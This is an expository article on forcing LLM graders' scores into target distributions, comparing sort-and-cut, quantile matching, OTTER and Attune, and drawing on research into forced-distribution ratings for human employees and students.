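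The closest test on real grading did not set a target score distribution. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports by software engineering students. In one condition, the model graded each report in a new session. In the other two, the prompt included all the earlier gradings, and the model graded the reports in alphabetical order in one condition and reverse alphabetical order in the other.

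Including the history shifted the grades significantly. Grades from the two orders did not differ significantly overall, but they agreed only moderately on which reports were better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53. Repeated runs without history agreed more closely, with a correlation of at least 0.67 on the full set of 180 reports. An operator who checked only the overall grades could therefore miss the effect of order on individual students.

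The grader was also best at finding weak reports in fresh sessions. Of the 12 reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower, it placed 5 (41.7%) in the bottom fifth, compared with 4 (33.3%) and 3 (25.0%) for the two orders with history. With so few reports, the difference could easily be chance. The history contained written feedback as well as grades, and a bare count might interfere less with the grading.

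## Imposing the shares after the grading

An operator can leave the target out of the prompt, collect the grader's raw output and have a program impose the shares afterwards. The grader then doesn't have to count anything, and the target can't change how it reads an answer. How well this works depends on how much information the raw output contains, and a single whole-number score per item is often not enough.

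### Sorting and cutting

The simplest program takes one score per item and a target distribution. It sorts the items from highest to lowest score and fills the bands from the top down. With 100 answers and the earlier target of 10% at 9–10, 20% at 7–8, 50% at 4–6 and 20% at 1–3, the first 10 answers go into the top band, the next 20 into the second, and so on. The shares always match the target, apart from rounding. The program uses only the order of the raw scores, so inflation that preserves the order doesn't change the result.

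Ties can force the program to put answers with the same score in different bands. Suppose the grader gives 60 of the 100 answers an 8 and scores the other 40 lower. The program fills the 10 places in the top band and the 20 in the second with answers that got an 8, then puts the remaining 30 at 4–6, even though the grader made no distinction between the 60.

The tie-breaking rule determines which of the tied answers get the top scores. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so the first ten tied answers in the file would get them. If the file lists answers by chatbot version, the top band could go entirely to one version. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias but adds no information. Each tied answer has a one in six chance of a top score, and two random runs would agree on fewer than two of the ten top answers on average. Keeping tied answers together would put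 either 0 or 60 answers in the top band instead of the required ten.

### Finer scores

A better tie-breaker is the probability-weighted score, which averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared it with the model's most likely score, using four models and two collections of response pairs with known preferences. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

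Their tie counts help explain why. When GPT-4o scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, the two responses had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs on one benchmark. The weighted score picked the preferred response in 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. The benchmark gives half credit for a tie, so breaking ties this well should add about 3.7 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from ties.

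Asking for scores on a longer scale is less dependable. On a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's ties fell to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 20%. Liu and colleagues tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset. Operators should also avoid rounding the weighted scores before sorting, because rounding GPT-4o's to whole numbers on the nine-point scale brought ties back to 16%.

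Weighted scores work less well if the model reasons first. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before the score, the average spread of its score probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, with most of the probability on one number. An operator whose model always reasons first, or whose provider doesn't reveal probabilities, can average the scores from several calls instead.

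Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined both ideas. They asked for a score out of 100, took the probability-weighted average and converted it back to a five-point scale. They then checked how often a model's scores for two responses conflicted with its verdict when comparing them directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. Probability weighting on the five-point scale alone cut them to 17.1%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because weighted averages rarely tie, and a tie counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

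The paper also proves that two sets of probabilities can share a most likely score but have different averages. The reverse is also possible, since a model that puts all its probability on 8 and one that splits it evenly between 7 and 9 both give a weighted score of 8. Exact ties therefore become rarer but don't disappear, and a cut between 8.31 and 8.30 may still be close to arbitrary.

### Matching a human score distribution

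Sorting and cutting needs the whole batch before it can score anything. Quantile matching instead learns a fixed conversion from a sample, which can then convert new scores one at a time:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of sample items that the grader scored j or lower. F_H⁻¹ converts that share into the lowest human score at which the humans' cumulative share is at least as large. Test designers have long used the same idea to convert marks between exams. The last column of this made-up example shows what each grader score becomes.

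| Score | Grader, share | Grader, this score or lower | Humans, share | Humans, this score or lower | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 35% | 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 20% | 95% | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5 |

The grader's 3s become 2s because 20% of its scores are 3 or lower, and the humans' cumulative share first reaches 20% at a score of 2. This brings the low scores closer to the humans', but 60% of items stay at 4 and 20% stay at 5. The conversion can't split a group of tied items, and it always maps the grader's highest score to the humans' highest score, however often the grader gives that score. The earth mover's distance to the human distribution falls only from 1.10 to 0.90.

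Using the midpoint of each group reduces the second problem. The 4s run from 20% to 80%, so their midpoint is 50%, which converts to a 3. The 5s become 4s, and the distance drops to 0.30. But nothing gets a 5 any more, because the tied groups are still too large to reproduce the human shares.

The formula needs only the two distributions, not the matching of human scores to items, so an operator with no human scores could use target percentages in place of F_H. For the same reason, the conversion can't reveal whether the grader is any good. Shuffling the grader's scores among the sample items would produce the same conversion.

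### How well quantile matching works

Subasic and colleagues tested a version called streaming quantile matching, which updates the conversion after each human-scored item. On a five-point scale, it only has to keep a running count of each score. They compared 17 methods on five datasets, using scores from GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and kept 30% of the items aside for testing. These are the median results for some of the methods, with the raw figures calculated from the published improvements:

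| Method | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with score probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of nearest examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

The two versions of quantile matching came closest to the human distributions. The second converts every score to which the model assigned a probability and keeps that probability, so it can separate items with the same printed score.

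Matching the distribution reduced accuracy on individual items very little. Quantile matching had an error within 0.01 of the lowest and a rate of exact matches within two percentage points of the highest. Isotonic regression, which fits the rising curve with the smallest squared error, got slightly more exact matches but moved the distribution further from the human one than the raw scores had been. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, also moved the distribution further away and got no more exact matches than quantile matching.

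These results don't contradict the earlier calculation that restoring the full spread can add a lot of squared error when a grader is weak, because Subasic and colleagues report absolute error. They also didn't test giving every item the same score, which can do well when most human scores are alike.

The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching could not have changed it, because the conversion never reverses the order of two items. The correction lowered the error by moving scores along the scale while keeping the items in the same order.

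A single conversion also assumes that a 4 means much the same thing for every item. On BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric, none of the methods got the error as low as most of them quickly did on other datasets. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate conversion for each rubric or quality.

### Assigning the whole batch at once

OTTER, which forces a classifier's labels into given shares, starts with the probability of each band for each item. It treats grading as an optimal transport problem, the problem of finding the cheapest way to move goods from sources to destinations with fixed capacities. Here the items are the sources, the bands are the destinations, and the target shares are the capacities.

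Let pᵢⱼ be the model's probability that item i belongs in band j. Putting the item there costs Cᵢⱼ = −log pᵢⱼ, so an unlikely band is expensive. The program then finds the plan π with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = 1/n for each item and Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = target share for each band

The first condition gives each of the n items equal weight and requires the program to assign all of that weight to the bands. The second fills every band to its quota. Each item's label is the band that receives most of its weight.

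Shin and colleagues illustrate this with two items and two bands, each of which should get one item. The model gives the first item a probability of 0.4 for band 1 and 0.6 for band 2, and the second item 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing the more likely band for each item would put both in band 2. Under the quota, putting the first item in band 1 and the second in band 2 has a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the reverse has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the program chooses the first arrangement.

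With two bands, this is the same as sorting items by their probability of being in the top band and cutting at the target share. With more bands, the full set of probabilities matters. An answer that is either brilliant or hopeless can have the same weighted score as one that is reliably average, and OTTER can treat the two differently. The program doesn't account for 7–8 being closer to 9–10 than 1–3 is, unless the model's probabilities reflect it.

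An operator who wants to correct a grader with new base rates seldom knows what shares are already built into the model's predictions. OTTER also removes this obstacle. If the model doubles the odds of the top band for every item, the penalty on each top label falls by the same amount. Every permitted plan contains the same number of top labels, so all the totals fall equally and the plan with the lowest total stays the same.

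Shin and colleagues' theorem on when forced labels minimise errors, described earlier, therefore doesn't require anyone to know what shares the model expects.

### OTTER's results with right and wrong targets

Shin and colleagues gave OTTER the true shares for 17 image datasets and four text datasets. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points on images and 15.5 on text. The text result is less impressive when compared with simpler rules. The last two columns below show what those rules would achieve on the three two-class text datasets, calculated from the published class ratios.

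| Dataset | BERT alone | BERT with OTTER | Random labels in the true shares | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| CivilComments | 48.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| GenderBias | 84.1% | 91.9% | 75.6% | 85.8% |

On the first two datasets, assigning labels at random in the true shares would be almost as accurate as OTTER. OTTER clearly used the model's evidence well only on the third. The image results are stronger evidence for OTTER. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised accuracy from 88.3% to 91.7%, whereas always picking the same class would be right 10% of the time, because the ten classes are equally common.

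The closest test to LLM grading used multiple-choice questions, where some models favour certain answer letters. Shin and colleagues shuffled the options, which made equal shares for each letter a sound target, and then imposed those shares. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 36.0% to 45.5%. Llama-2-13B was much less biased toward particular letters, and its accuracy barely changed (62.9% to 62.8%).

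A wrong target makes some mistakes unavoidable. If 30% of answers belong in the top band and the quota is 10%, at least 20% of all answers will get the wrong band, even if the grader is perfect. Shin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the plan can move. The bound grows with the error in the target and in the probabilities, but it includes a constant that is hard to calculate, so an operator can't use it to work out how many labels will change. In their experiments, accuracy fell roughly linearly as they moved the target away from the true shares, at a rate that varied by dataset.

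They also estimated the shares from ten labelled examples per class. With these estimates, OTTER was less accurate than the original model on 13 of the 17 image datasets but more accurate on all four text datasets. The text datasets had only two or three classes, while some of the image datasets had hundreds. A grading scale with a handful of bands looks more like the text datasets, but four datasets are too few to show that estimated shares would make grading more accurate.

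Because OTTER needs the whole batch, Shin and colleagues made a second version that scores items one at a time. It learns a multiplier for each class from OTTER's labels on an earlier batch, then applies those multipliers to new items, so new batches no longer have to meet the quota. This version beat the uncorrected model on only 9 of the 17 image datasets.

*GeoTTER* (Lee, Chakraborty and Lokhande, 2026) extended the method by using similarities between items. It groups similar images, adjusts the costs to favour labels that suit the group, and then averages each image's assignment with those of its nearest neighbours. Given the true shares, it improved on OTTER by a median of 2.13%. When it estimated the shares from unlabelled images, it was less accurate than the uncorrected model on 12 of 17 datasets.

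Averaging neighbours may suit grading less well. Two photographs that look alike usually show the same kind of object, but two essays on the same topic can differ greatly in quality. The averaging also comes after the program has imposed the shares, so the final labels may not match those shares exactly.

Lee and colleagues also tested a common shortcut that solves a smoothed version of the transport problem. It matched OTTER on many datasets but did far worse on others. On Caltech101, for example, its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 88.7% for OTTER. An operator grading a few hundred answers doesn't need the shortcut, because the exact program took less than a thousandth of a second for 512 items.

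### Comparisons with a soft target

Attune, the scoring tool that fits a target to comparisons between items, begins with neither scores nor band probabilities. A language model compares a sample of pairs and records a win for one item or a tie. An integer program, which searches for the best set of whole-number scores, then minimises

Σ w·v + Σ_g (over_g + under_g)

The first sum is over the comparisons. For each one, v is 1 if the final scores contradict it and 0 if they don't. The weight w is twice as large for ties as for wins. The second sum is over the bands, where over_g and under_g are the number of items by which band g exceeds or falls short of its target.

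If A beat B, the program must also satisfy

s(A) − s(B) ≥ 1 − M·v

where s is the final score and M is the number of points on the scale. When v is 0, A has to score at least one point more than B. When v is 1, any pair of scores is allowed, but the program pays the penalty. Chopra and colleagues made the comparisons soft in this way because language models can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores satisfies all three.

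The target is also soft. Suppose ten answers go into two bands and the target allows one top answer. In the model's comparisons, A and B tie, each beats the other eight, and those eight all tie with one another. Let w be 1 for a win and 2 for a tie. A strict quota puts only A at the top, which contradicts B's tie with A and B's eight wins, for a penalty of 10. Putting both at the top contradicts no comparisons, and the penalty is 2 because one band has one answer too many and the other has one too few. Attune would therefore give two top scores instead of one.

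A strict quota suits cases where the number of places is fixed. A soft quota makes more sense when the target is an estimate, and a large miss shows the operator that the comparisons don't match the target, a mismatch that a strict quota hides.

The strength of a soft target depends on its weight relative to the rest of the objective. In Attune's objective, moving one item from an overfull band to an underfull one always lowers the penalty by 2, but the number of comparisons per item grows with the batch, reaching the hundreds for 500 items. The same target will therefore have less influence on a large batch than on a small one unless the operator shrinks w, the weight on the comparisons. The comparisons also take a lot of compute, since 500 items need tens of thousands of them.

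Users can impose hard limits on particular items, such as fixing one patient's severity at 3 or restricting it to between 1 and 3. The program always enforces these limits, even when that means missing the target distribution.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides the target | Can score a new item alone | Meets the target exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and cut | A score for every item in the batch | No | Yes, but the tie-break may decide who gets what |
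| Quantile matching | The grader's scores on a sample; human scores too, if they supply the target | Yes | Only roughly |
| OTTER | A probability for every item and band | Only in its second version | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Attune | Comparisons between many pairs of items | No | Only if the comparisons allow it |

An operator who has only whole-number scores can sort the items and cut the list into bands, but should first check how many items are tied at each boundary. An operator who has band probabilities can use OTTER, provided the probabilities are informative about every band and not just the most likely one. Quantile matching and OTTER's second version each learn a fixed rule from one sample and apply it to new items, so they don't force the same shares on every later batch.

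None of these methods can fix a wrong ordering by relabelling scores. Grader X from the earlier example already meets its target, so sorting and cutting would leave every item in its band, and quantile matching would leave every score unchanged. Attune could order the items better, but only because its comparisons would add information that X's scores don't contain.

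## Small batches, changing quality and wrong targets

A quota can put items in the wrong band even if the grader orders them perfectly. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers deserve the top band. The grader scores them in random batches of ten and must put exactly two from each batch in the top band, which matches the true share. But a random batch may contain no answers that deserve the top band, or four. The grader still puts the two best answers there, so the number of answers in the wrong band is the difference between two and the number that deserve the top band.

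| Deserving answers in the batch | Share of batches | Answers in the wrong band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 1 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 2 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 3 or more |

The quota matches the number of deserving answers in only 30% of batches, and on average 0.97 answers per batch land in the wrong band. Half of these errors are undeserved top scores, and the rest are answers that deserved a top score but didn't get one. About 24% of all top scores therefore go to answers that don't deserve them.

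### The square-root rule

Larger batches reduce the error rate, and a short derivation shows how fast. Let N be the batch size and p the true share. Count each answer as 1 if it deserves the top band and 0 if it doesn't. Each count has a variance of p(1 − p), and the variances of independent answers add up, so the number of deserving answers has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). In a large batch, that number roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. So

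average number in the wrong band ≈ √(2Np(1 − p)/π)

For ten answers this gives 1.01, already close to the true figure. *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (Elezović, 2026) gives the exact formula, which goes back to Abraham de Moivre. When Np is a whole number, it is 2Np(1 − p) times the chance that a batch contains exactly Np deserving answers. For ten answers, that is 2 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.302 = 0.97.

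| Batch size | Average number in the wrong band | Share of the batch | Top scores that are undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 9.7% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A batch 100 times as large has ten times as many errors, so its error rate is a tenth as high. For 1,000 answers, applying the quota separately to each of 100 batches of ten would produce about 97 errors, while applying it once to the whole set would produce about 10. Applying it once requires scores that mean the same thing across the whole set, which is hard to get if the model graded the answers in small batches.

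### Batches that differ in quality

The calculation assumes random batches. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated what happens when batches aren't random, using employees instead of chatbot answers. The simulated company had 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each manager knew the exact ranking of their team and had to label one person as top and one as bottom. McEntire then checked whether those people were in the top or bottom 15% of the company.

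With random teams of seven, 32% of the bottom labels were wrong. This matches the calculated rate, since a bottom label is wrong whenever no team member belongs to the bottom 15%, which has a probability of 0.85⁷, or 32%. When about half of the variation in ability was between teams, the error rate rose to 53%.

McEntire exaggerates in describing such outcomes as indistinguishable from random allocation, since labels assigned at random would be wrong 85% of the time. In the tests of team size, the share of labels that were wrong fell from 44% in teams of five to 23% in teams of nine. But one label per team of nine covers only 11% of the staff, and the number of people who belonged in the bottom 15% but did not receive the label rose from 38 to 64.

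An operator can create the same problem by filling each batch with answers from one day, one topic or one version of the chatbot. Shuffling the answers first removes the clustering and has no drawback, unless each topic has its own rubric and the grader has to see that topic's answers together.

### When the system improves

Now suppose the operator improves the chatbot until 50% of its answers deserve the top band, but leaves the quota at 20%. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 deserve a top score but only 200 get one. The reported share is 20% both before and after, so it doesn't show the improvement of 30 percentage points.

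A larger batch doesn't fix a wrong target, because the square-root rule covers only random sampling error. A wrong target lowered OTTER's accuracy, but Shin and colleagues found that a somewhat wrong target could still give better accuracy than no correction when the model's implicit label distribution was badly off.

The standard for the top band has also changed. If the whole range of quality moved up without spreading out, an answer now has to match the best 5% of the old chatbot's answers to get a top score, where matching the best 20% used to be enough. The fixed share would hide a decline too. If only 5% of answers deserved the top band, the operator would still report 20%, and three in four of those top scores would be undeserved.

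### Which comparisons survive

An operator can still tell which of two systems is better by grading them in one pool. If the pool has 500 answers from the old chatbot and 500 from the improved one, a 20% quota allows 200 top scores. Under the same assumption about how quality moved, about 45 of these go to the old version and 155 to the new one. That is 9% of the old version's answers and 31% of the new one's, while the true shares are 20% and 50%. The measured shares would change again if a third system joined the pool.

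A quota can even rank two systems in the wrong order if they differ in consistency. For example, a steady system might have 50 of 100 answers just above the standard, while an erratic one has 30 of 100 far above it. A 20% quota allows 40 top scores in the combined pool of 200. The erratic system gets 30 and the steady one gets 10, although the steady system has more answers above the standard. The quota measures which system produces more of the very best answers, but an operator may have wanted to know which one meets the standard more often.

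Comparing last month with this month fails if each month has its own pool, because both months will show 20%. The operator can avoid this by regrading some of last month's answers alongside the new ones. This also ensures the same version of the grader scores both sets.

A fixed share can also hide a change in the grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same pool of machine learning research proposals. Between Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Anyone watching only the selected share would have seen 30% both times. Ties probably explain much of the turnover, because 93% of the scores were identical. For comparison, two random selections of 30% would differ by 70% on average.

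Changes in level can also be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a version upgrade moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Keeping the old version is not always possible, as one provider restricted access to a model version during the study. The paper recommends rescoring a fixed set of work on a schedule. A check with only 20 essays caught four of the five shifts it tested.

An operator can use this check with the raw scores to tell whether the answers or the grader has changed. If the fixed set's scores stay the same while scores for new answers rise, the answers have probably improved. If both rise by the same amount, the grader has probably become more lenient. The operator can't detect either change from scores that have already been adjusted to fit a quota.

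When a fixed share of answers must fall in each band, the pass rate against a quality or safety threshold depends on the quota, not on the answers. Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if under 5% of its answers are unsafe, and the grader must put 4% of them in the "unsafe" band. The chatbot will always pass, even if a third of its answers are unsafe. With a quota of 6%, it would fail however safe its answers were.

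Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, similarly distinguish ranking systems from claiming that a system has reached a certain level. They compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of expensive expert judgement. When they computed 95% confidence intervals from a cheaper grader's raw scores, the intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs.

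They then corrected the cheap scores using answers from one configuration and checked the correction on a small labelled sample from each of the others. The correction held for three of them. For the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average, a large error compared with the 0.72 they give as an example of a system's score. They recommend repeating the check for each new system or time period, and making no claim about the level of the scores if it fails. A quota can't replace this check, because if each configuration had its own pool and a 20% quota for top scores, the unhelpful one would get as many top scores as the rest.

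### Manufactured failures

A quota for the bottom band forces a grader to give low scores to acceptable answers when few answers are bad. The earlier target put 20% of answers at 1–3. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers deserve those scores, a set of 200 contains about two bad answers, but the grader must score 40 at 1–3. Even a perfect grader, which would include both bad answers in the 40, would produce about 38 false alarms.

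Compulsory bottom labels are wrong most often on the strongest teams. The settings of McEntire's simulation with unequal teams imply that if a team's average ability is one standard deviation above the company's, its bottom label is wrong about 98% of the time. For a team one standard deviation below the company's average, the figure is about 1%. The strong team's manager has made no mistake in ranking, since the person with the label really is the weakest of the seven.

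The damage depends on what the operator does with the labels. If the 40 answers go to a human reviewer, the reviewer wastes some time but finds the two bad ones. If the prompt also asks for a reason for every low score, the model has to find fault with 38 sound answers. An operator who trains the next chatbot on these labels would teach it to avoid good answers.

### One target for different subgroups

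A target that is right for a whole dataset can be wrong for every part of it. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers to factual questions deserve the top band, but only 10% of its answers to requests for advice. With 500 of each, a single 20% quota across the whole set lets a perfect grader put every deserving answer in the top band, 150 factual and 50 advice. Separate 20% quotas would put 100 answers from each group there, so 50 factual answers would be scored too low, 50 advice answers would be scored too high, and the real gap of 20 percentage points between the groups would disappear.

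Separate quotas for each group can help if the grader is biased, for example if it scores Basque text lower than equally good English text. A single quota would carry that bias into the final scores, while separate quotas would remove it if each group truly had the same share of work in each band. The operator can't tell from the grader's scores alone whether a gap between groups comes from the work or from the grader, so they need some human scores from each group.

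Developers who filter web text to train language models face this choice for hundreds of languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) used simple rules, such as limits on repeated text, to remove poor documents. The developers had to set the cut-offs separately for each language, and one option was to remove the same fraction of text that the English cut-offs removed from English. They compared five ways of setting the cut-offs by training 207 small models across nine languages.

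The equal-fraction method did best for one of the three groups of filters, removing exactly 10% did best for another, and a cut-off based on the average and spread did best for the third. For the two methods based on shares, the developers mostly computed the cut-offs on Wikipedia and applied them to web text, so a language with worse web text could lose more of it. Fixing the share on reference text and letting it vary on web text avoids much of the harm of a quota, but it assumes that Wikipedia is about equally good in every language.

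*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also suggests that the best share of text to keep depends on the language. Its evidence is weaker, because changing only the filter's random seed moved accuracy by 0.3% in Arabic and 0.8% in French.

### Where targets come from

Many operators base their target on past human grades. Such a target becomes outdated when the work changes, when the people or systems producing it change, or when the human graders' standards shift. It may also have been slightly wrong from the start. If the true share is 20% and the operator estimates it from 100 randomly chosen items, the square-root rule applies again, and the estimate is off by 3.2 percentage points on average. A quota copied from human scores can't adjust to a change in the true shares, though some corrections fitted on those scores can.

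A target can also be a policy choice, such as keeping the best 10% of documents because that is how much text the developer wants. Such a target can stop serving its purpose, even though it can't be false. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) tests the share by comparing models trained on the top 10%, 15% or 20% of documents in Chinese, German and French. Keeping 10% worked well when the filter was trained on one set of examples, but keeping more worked better with filters trained on a smaller set. A developer who replaces the filter should therefore test the share again.

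The third source is a guess, such as "about 10% should score 9 or 10" from an operator who has never counted how many do. A guess is not tied to a date or sample, so the operator can't tell when to revise it. It is safest as a rough starting point that human scores can replace.

### Fixed places and claims about quality

A quota is the right tool when the number of review slots is fixed. A team that can review only 20 answers a day can use one without assuming that exactly 20 answers are bad. The small-batch problem remains if the team divides the slots too finely. With two slots for each of ten topics, for example, it will miss the third-worst answer in a topic that has many bad ones.

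Choosing training data works similarly. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) used LLM graders to train small, efficient models that score web text, then kept roughly the top 30% or 40% of the text. They chose graders based on how well the graders ranked documents, since ranking matters more here than matching a particular scale. Gemma-3-27B ranked documents best and reliably identified good ones, although it was relatively poor at giving the same scores as humans.

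However, being in the top 30% of a poor collection doesn't make a document good. A claim about quality needs a standard that doesn't change with the rest of the pool. The same problem arises for human graders in national exams and under university grade caps. An operator who needs to fill a fixed number of places and also make claims about quality can rank the answers to fill the places, then check each chosen answer against the rubric. If there are 20 places for excellent answers and only 12 answers meet the standard, the operator can leave the other eight places empty, or fill them with weaker answers without calling those excellent.

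## Forced distributions among human graders

Employers and universities have imposed score distributions on human graders for decades. People also drift toward a distribution of their own when nobody gives them a target. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained this in the 1960s with range-frequency theory, which treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. People place an item by its position between the worst and best items they have met, and they tend to use every category about equally often:

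J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the judgement of an item, from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. R is the item's position in the range, (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest). F is the share of the other items that are worse than it, and w is the weight on R, often about one half.

Suppose an essay has a true quality of 80, and the grader reads it with five others. In both sets below, the worst essay is a 50 and the best is a 100, so R is 0.6.

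| The other essays | R | F | Rating on a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 60, 65, 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 50, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

The same essay loses almost three points because the essays graded with it are better. A model that scores one answer per call has no other answers to compare it with, so this mechanism can't spread its scores. When models score answers in batches, each score depends on the other answers in the batch, though that doesn't show that the models follow Parducci's formula.

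Staff appraisals tend to cluster in one or two grades, whereas equal use of a five-grade scale would put 20% of staff in each. Kampkötter and Sliwka (2015), in *The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices*, report that 81% of white-collar staff at the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker got the middle grade, and 83% of staff at a large Italian bank got one of the top two.

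Parducci's subjects judged things like the sizes of squares, whereas managers rate colleagues whose bonuses may depend on the result. In one call centre with objective performance records, supervisors gave better ratings for the same performance to people they had worked with longer. An LLM grader's scores can bunch just as tightly, but not because it is protecting colleagues. A remedy that works by overcoming managers' reluctance to give colleagues low ratings may therefore do little for a model.

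### Forced grades and effort

In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (*Management Science*, 2013), Berger, Harbring and Sliwka tested a grading quota in the laboratory. Each fixed group had one supervisor and three workers matched on ability. In each of eight rounds, the workers did a tedious task, everyone in the group saw the results, and the supervisor graded each worker from 1 (best) to 5. A 1 was worth €10 and a 5 was worth nothing, but participants were paid for only one round, drawn at random.

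Supervisors who could grade freely gave more than 80% of workers a 1 or a 2. Supervisors with a quota had to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3 and one a 4 or 5. Output rose by about 6% under the quota, and by 12% in versions where supervisors bore part of the cost of the bonuses. The effect was less clear when participants had already worked without the quota.

The quota lowered output in another version, where workers could block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds if they gave up their own for three.

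The gain seems to have come from competition. Workers apparently eased off when they could get a high bonus without working harder, which the quota made impossible. In a 2010 version of the paper, Berger and colleagues also found that output rose after supervisors chose to differentiate between workers, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on forcing them to.

None of this carries over to an LLM grader scoring finished work. Limiting the grader to two top scores can't improve a chatbot answer that has already been written. Higher output also doesn't show that the grades became more accurate, which is what an operator would want to know. Human effort has a rough counterpart only if the operator trains the next chatbot on the scores.

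The US government's personnel office has proposed forced distributions for federal employees. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, doubts that this will work. It says the office understates the limits of its evidence and how mixed employers' experience with forced ranking has been.

### Separating people who are nearly equal

Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, tested for less extreme failures of cooperation than sabotage. They ran three experiments, each with 20 teams of three workers and a supervisor. The supervisor divided a bonus pool after every round. Under the quota, one worker got two thirds of the pool, one got a third and one got nothing.

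In the first two experiments, participants sorted cards into sequences, alone or together. In the third, each worker had a different piece of the information needed to answer a question, such as the population of Brazil, and could share it in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't read.

| Result | Supervisor free to choose | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sort cards alone | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
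| Time to sort cards as a team | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Error in the shared-information task | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Task-relevant statements in the chatroom | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The quota made people work faster when they worked alone but slower when they worked together, and it made them share less of what they knew. Workers rated their bonuses as less fair under the quota in both cooperative tasks, but not significantly differently when they worked alone.

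The loss of cooperation has no parallel in an LLM grader, but the supervisor's position in the team card task does. The only formal measure of performance was the team's time, which didn't show how much each worker had contributed. Supervisors who could choose made 58% of the bonuses exactly equal. Supervisors under the quota had to give one person €30 and another nothing, whether or not they had seen a difference that justified it.

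An LLM grader is in the same position when a prompt tells it to spread out the scores of answers that are almost equally good. It can always give them different scores, and it can probably give reasons for the differences. The operator should check whether the same answers get the highest scores when the grader scores them again.

*Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) reports two experiments in which raters found a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than a traditional rating scale, especially when the people they were rating differed little or when the ratings served administrative purposes. A model may fill a quota without any sign of difficulty, so the operator loses a warning that a human rater might have given.

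Small distinctions can also do harm unrelated to accuracy. Kampkötter and Sliwka describe a multinational company where managers with the same grade received slightly different bonuses. In Germany, the company told each manager what percentage of the standard bonus they had received, and those below 100% were less satisfied with their jobs. In the United States, it told managers only the amount, and there was no such effect. The harm in Germany was resentment at falling below a visible benchmark, which an operator grading chatbot answers can ignore.

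Some employers have gone further and dismissed the people ranked lowest. The simulations in *A new hope for rank and yank* suggest that a probation period before dismissal could keep some of the resulting gains in workforce quality while seeming fairer. If dismissals remove weak performers, fewer of the remaining staff deserve the bottom grade, but the quota stays the same. A fixed quota for chatbot answers likewise becomes less accurate as the chatbot improves.

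### Telling graders the shares without enforcing them

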